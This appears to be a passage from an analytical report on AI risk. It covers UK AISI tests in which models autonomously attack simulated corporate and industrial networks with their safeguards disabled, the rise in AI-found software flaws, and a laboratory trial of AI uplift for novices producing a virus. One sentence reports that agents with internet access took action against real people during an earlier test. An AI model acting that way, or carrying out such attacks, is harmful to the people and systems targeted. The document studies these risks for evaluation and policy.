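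A company that counts only its own losses will set its thresholds too high, because most of the harm falls on other people. Jones reasons that if a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. If AI posed that risk to everyone over two decades, society could justify spending about 5% of GDP a year to remove it. This leaves out how well the spending would work, but he considers a third of 1% of US GDP, about $100 billion a year, easy to justify.

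One company's safeguards also achieve little if attackers can switch to an equally capable model that has none. Anthropic cited a version of this problem as its reason for changing its policy in February 2026. It had previously promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever its competitors did. It now commits to some measures on its own and recommends stricter ones for the whole industry, without promising to follow those if others don't.

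## What tests of dangerous tasks have found

To estimate the harm a new model could add, you need to know how much it raises an attacker's chance of completing each stage of an attack. Experts' guesses about this have been poor, so researchers have started to measure it. In cybersecurity, they let AI models attack simulated company networks. In biology, they give some novices AI and others only the internet, and compare how far each group gets.

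By December 2026 the best models had broken into the hardest simulated network in every completed attempt, but the largest laboratory trial had found no clear benefit from AI. Both results are limited, because the network had no human defenders and the laboratory trial used models from mid-2025.

### Attacks on simulated networks

Many tests of hacking skill are puzzles called capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to find a weakness in a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. A real attack takes dozens of steps across many computers, and an attacker who can do each step separately may still fail to combine them. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, wanted a better test because the puzzles are too small and unrealistic and poorly represent the monitoring that real intruders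 face.

AISI now builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must plan and carry out a whole attack by itself. The one it has used most, The Last Ones, is a small corporate network of about 20 computers. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The attacker starts with access to the network.

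In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, doing so in 3 of 10 runs. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* found that a newer version of Mythos Preview did better still. The newer version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an industrial control system. The earlier version had got stuck in that range's ordinary office computers.

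By the summer, The Last Ones was nearly useless for telling the best models apart. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* describes GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 as nearly completing it. AISI had meanwhile built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that the two OpenAI models had solved it.

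| Model | Range | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
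| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Small differences in the table mean little, because three successes in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate from 7% to 65%. GPT-5.5 had two completions in ten instead of three in an earlier report, summarised in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

### How sudden the jump was

Success on single puzzles rose more gradually than success on whole attacks. On AISI's expert-level puzzles, the pass rates were 49% for Claude Opus 4.7, 52% for GPT-5.4, 69% for Mythos Preview and 71% for GPT-5.5. At that point, only Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones.

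O-ring arithmetic explains part of the contrast. Suppose a model has the same chance of passing each of the 32 steps, and a run ends at the first failure. To average 16 steps, as Opus 4.6 did, the model would have to pass each step about 95.3% of the time, and it would finish 22% of its runs. To average 22 steps, as Mythos Preview did, it would have to pass each step about 97.6% of the time, and it would finish 46%. Raising the pass rate per step by just over two percentage points would therefore double the number of completed attacks.

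Both models finished fewer runs than this formula predicts, as they would if some of the later steps were especially hard. Ten runs are too few to be sure, since a model with a 22% chance of finishing would fail ten times in a row about 9% of the time. But the average for Mythos Preview is also evidence that some later steps were harder. Its three complete runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so the other seven averaged about 18, barely more than the average for Opus 4.6. Most of the rise in the average therefore came from the three complete runs, and progress on the range was less smooth than the two averages make it look.

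The models' underlying skill was also growing unusually fast. AISI measures the same kind of time horizon as METR, but for cybersecurity tasks. In November 2025, it estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. AISI couldn't tell how far above, because Mythos Preview passed all six of its longest tasks every time. The jump on The Last Ones was therefore real, though all-or-nothing scoring made it look sharper.

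The jump was much bigger on Zero Energy. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, never solved it, while GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, which implies a true success rate of at least 76%, with 95% confidence. The security company Irregular found a smaller improvement when it compared the same two models on its own tests. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that average success on a set of attack scenarios rose from 27% to 59%. On challenges involving real software and hardware, average success rose from 14% to 63% at the easiest level and from 17% to 39% at the third level. Neither model solved any challenges at the fourth and hardest level.

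The same upgrade therefore looks like a jump from complete failure to complete success on one test and like a doubling on another. Zero Energy happened to be too hard for the old model but not for the new one. An estimate of risk depends on which test is more like the targets that attackers care about. Probably neither resembles the networks of most small companies, which are easier to attack.

### What more computing buys

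The same model can also do better on these tests when it is allowed to use more tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with Irregular, found that each doubling of the token budget raises a model's success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Models released before November 2025 gained less from the extra tokens.

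AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings of the token budget, so each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points if the gains are even. Returns then diminish with each extra token, because the last doubling needs about 25 million more tokens to produce the same gain as the first, which takes 2 million.

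Irregular proposes judging a budget by its cost per success, the attacker's version of cost per accepted result. In AISI's example, a success takes 40 million tokens at the small budget and 167 million at the large one. An attacker who will accept any victim has little reason to pay for long runs, so tests with small budgets may describe that threat fairly well. They are more likely to understate the danger to a specific, well-chosen target, which may take a long run to breach.

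Long runs are cheap compared with the possible damage. In AISI's tests, runs of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. A safety assessment that stops at 2 million tokens to save money could miss a capability that a criminal could buy for $60 or less.

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra also differ in cost, though both solved Zero Energy in every completed run. The median successful run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The same budget would therefore pay for about two and a half times as many attacks with GPT-6.2 Astra.

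### Missing defenders and disabled safeguards

Zero Energy had automated security controls but no people watching for and responding to intruders. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists this among several limits. The network was smaller than most corporate ones and had no cloud systems or real users. A setup mistake also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, so the result is better evidence about moving through a network than about getting into one.

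Human defenders could greatly reduce an attacker's chance of success, because the attacker has to escape notice at every step. Suppose defenders have a 5% chance of noticing and stopping the attacker at each of 32 steps. Even a model that never made a mistake would then succeed only 19% of the time. If the chance were 2%, it would succeed 52% of the time. The tests don't show which figure is closer to reality, and in AISI's earlier ranges the models were not penalized for setting off alarms, so they had no reason to avoid them. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends that tests include active defenders.

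In other ways, Zero Energy may understate what the models can do, and AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling". The models had no internet access, which a real attacker would have, but withholding it makes the test safer. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how agents with internet access took action against real people during an earlier test, after which the institute paused its riskiest evaluations and tightened its controls.

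AISI also switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards. Most GPT-6.2 Astra users can't get the version AISI tested, because OpenAI restricts the more permissive version to vetted security specialists. The results therefore overstate what an ordinary customer could do with the model, unless they get around the safeguards.

These test results may be a better guide to what anybody will be able to do in the following year. AISI found that the best open-weight models in mid-2026 matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, and users can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. If the four-to-seven-month gap holds, an open model as capable as GPT-6 Astra could arrive within months. AISI doesn't promise that it will, because the open models it tested had not yet had to match the jump in capability that came with Mythos Preview.

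None of these tests measures uplift. A human expert could complete The Last Ones without AI, so a model would mostly save an expert time and money, but a novice may have had almost no chance without one. To measure uplift for novices, researchers would have to compare how they do on the same range with and without a model, as has been done with biology tasks.

### A steady share of a growing number of flaws

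AI's skill at finding weaknesses shows up in public records of software flaws. Each newly disclosed flaw gets a number in a public catalogue called CVE. On 13 November 2026, the security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 new entries for the year. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) compares this with 48,150 for all of 2025, a figure from a separate tracker that had a slightly lower count for 2026, 97,664. VulnCheck believes that researchers found most of the 2026 flaws with the help of AI, according to *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026).

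Attackers use only a small fraction of these flaws, about 1.4% according to VulnCheck. That share has stayed roughly the same while the total has doubled, so the number of exploited flaws has roughly doubled too. At 1.4%, attackers would have exploited about 670 of the flaws from 2025 and about 1,400 of those from the first ten and a half months of 2026.

Google's Threat Intelligence Group counts far fewer exploited flaws, presumably because it uses a stricter definition, but its figures are rising too. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports 141 flaws that researchers disclosed and attackers exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The yearly rate rose by about two thirds, while monthly disclosures doubled between January and August.

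For now, AI seems to help more with finding flaws than with using them. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports a July finding by VulnCheck that attackers had exploited about 1% of the flaws discovered with AI. Researchers looking for flaws to report will tend to find many that no criminal would bother with. The share could still rise, because attackers have had little time to use the most recent flaws and some attacks go undetected for months.

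Counts of exploited flaws also miss attacks that reuse old flaws, because each flaw counts once whether attackers use it against one company or ten thousand. On 3 November, officials at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws found (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

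In Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says that none of the weaknesses exploited in the AI-driven attacks were new, and that the AI agents used tools a typical attacker could already get. The agents made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. In the basic estimate of harm, this raises the number of attempts, which was never the main cause of added risk in the nine scenarios that Murray and colleagues modelled. The NCSC's account doesn't measure losses, so it doesn't refute their models, but it is a reason to give the number of attempts more weight.

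The agency also mentions cheap, capable open models and illegal resellers of access to closed ones. An attacker who only needs to apply ordinary skills many times may not need the best model. For this kind of crime, a lower price for last year's capability could matter more than the latest result on Zero Energy.

### Repair as the new bottleneck

Finding a software flaw does no good until someone fixes it. Anthropic's Glasswing programme uses AI to look for flaws in widely used software. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, published by Infosecurity Magazine in November 2026, reports VulnCheck's review of the programme's public ledger. The ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4% of the total had been fixed.

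Some of the reports were probably too recent to have been dealt with, so the share should rise. But you would expect this gap when one step in a process speeds up and the next does not. Suppose maintainers receive 100 reports a month and can fix 80, so the backlog grows by 20 a month. If a better model doubles the number of reports and maintainers still fix 80, the backlog grows by 120 a month, six times as fast. The extra reports don't increase the number of repairs, although they may help maintainers choose more serious flaws to fix.

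Large organisations are fixing software flaws faster. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that major technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand in one month. Small projects run by volunteers probably can't keep up, even if AI writes the fixes, because someone still has to check that a fix doesn't break anything else.

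Then users have to install the fix. Google's researchers think attackers may be gaining more from using AI to study flaws that companies have already published and patched than to look for new ones. If so, publishing a fix helps users who install it quickly but may leave everyone else worse off for a while.

If attackers use about one flaw in 70, a firm also has reason to pay for a model that is better at identifying which flaws to fix first. In *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, Abdullahi (2026) advises security teams to consider evidence of exploitation, which of their systems are exposed and what an attack would cost the business, instead of relying on a flaw's severity score. A model that sorts the existing list a little more accurately may be worth more to such a team than one that finds twice as many flaws.

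### Novices in a laboratory

Work with living material can't be copied or rerun like an attack on a simulated network, so tests of biological uplift are slow and expensive. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial, from the research organisation Active Site. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI. This is the trial whose result most forecasters had overestimated.

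The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their tasks modelled the stages of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions for reaching it. People in the AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

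The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial found no benefit, but its results are compatible with AI having more than doubled the chance of success.

With so few successes, the trial had little chance of detecting a moderate benefit. By a standard calculation, it would have missed a true doubling of the success rate more than half the time. If AI raised success by a quarter on one of the three core tasks and made no difference to the other two, about 8% of people would complete all three. In a group of 77, that is roughly one more person than without AI.

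Some results suggest a benefit of that size. In the AI group, 69% of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others. The difference falls just short of statistical significance, but it is significant among people who attended nearly all the sessions. The AI group also finished that task about six days earlier on average. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 stages, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group reached the stage. Pooling the tasks, they estimate that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

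Models of that period already did better than experts on many written biology tests. Several things could explain why this ability helped people so little in the lab. The models often made errors on a task that required analysing genetic sequences, so although people with AI asked for materials sooner, they were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because much of the skill is manual and easier to show than to describe. People with AI also had less confidence in it in the eighth week than in the second.

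A better model could correct the errors in analysis. It would help less with unsteady hands, although a model that can see photographs or video may point out what somebody is doing wrong. AI has improved a great deal since the trial, as the rise in acceptance rates on the Remote Labor Index shows. That index covers digital work, so it would be a mistake to expect a similar rise in the laboratory. Still, a null result for models from mid-2025 is weak evidence about those of December 2026.

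The null result is more informative because the model had no filters, so safeguards can't explain why people gained little from it. When a model succeeds without safeguards, as on Zero Energy, the test may overstate the danger of the version sold to the public.

The trial also differed from a real attack in ways that could make it understate or overstate the risk. It lasted eight weeks, while somebody determined to do harm could work for years, or with others. But the participants had a stocked laboratory, whereas an attacker would have to obtain equipment and materials without attracting attention. Most of the participants were undergraduates, so the trial did not measure how much AI would help trained biologists, who in Righetti's estimate account for most of today's risk.

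### Written and computer-based tasks

Most public studies of AI and biological skills have used written plans or questions instead of laboratory work. These written tests are cheaper and can cover more of the knowledge an attacker would need. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) draws on eight sets of tasks. Ten people without a science background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. Another 47, who had a science background and could program, did longer tasks on a computer, typically one each.

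A study that collects hundreds of answers from ten people can measure fairly precisely how those ten do with AI. But if one of them is unusually good at questioning a model, the group's average shifts, so the results are a weak basis for estimating how many of a million people could do as well.

A large gain on written tasks also doesn't imply an equally large gain in the laboratory, because the effect there depends on whether planning or bench work is the bottleneck. Written tests can't show which it is, but the Active Site trial provides limited evidence that it is bench work.

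Larger laboratory trials would help, but models may be improving too quickly for their results to stay current. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, a trial would need about 500 people, more than three times as many as Active Site recruited. Active Site's trial ended in August 2025, and the results were published in February 2026.
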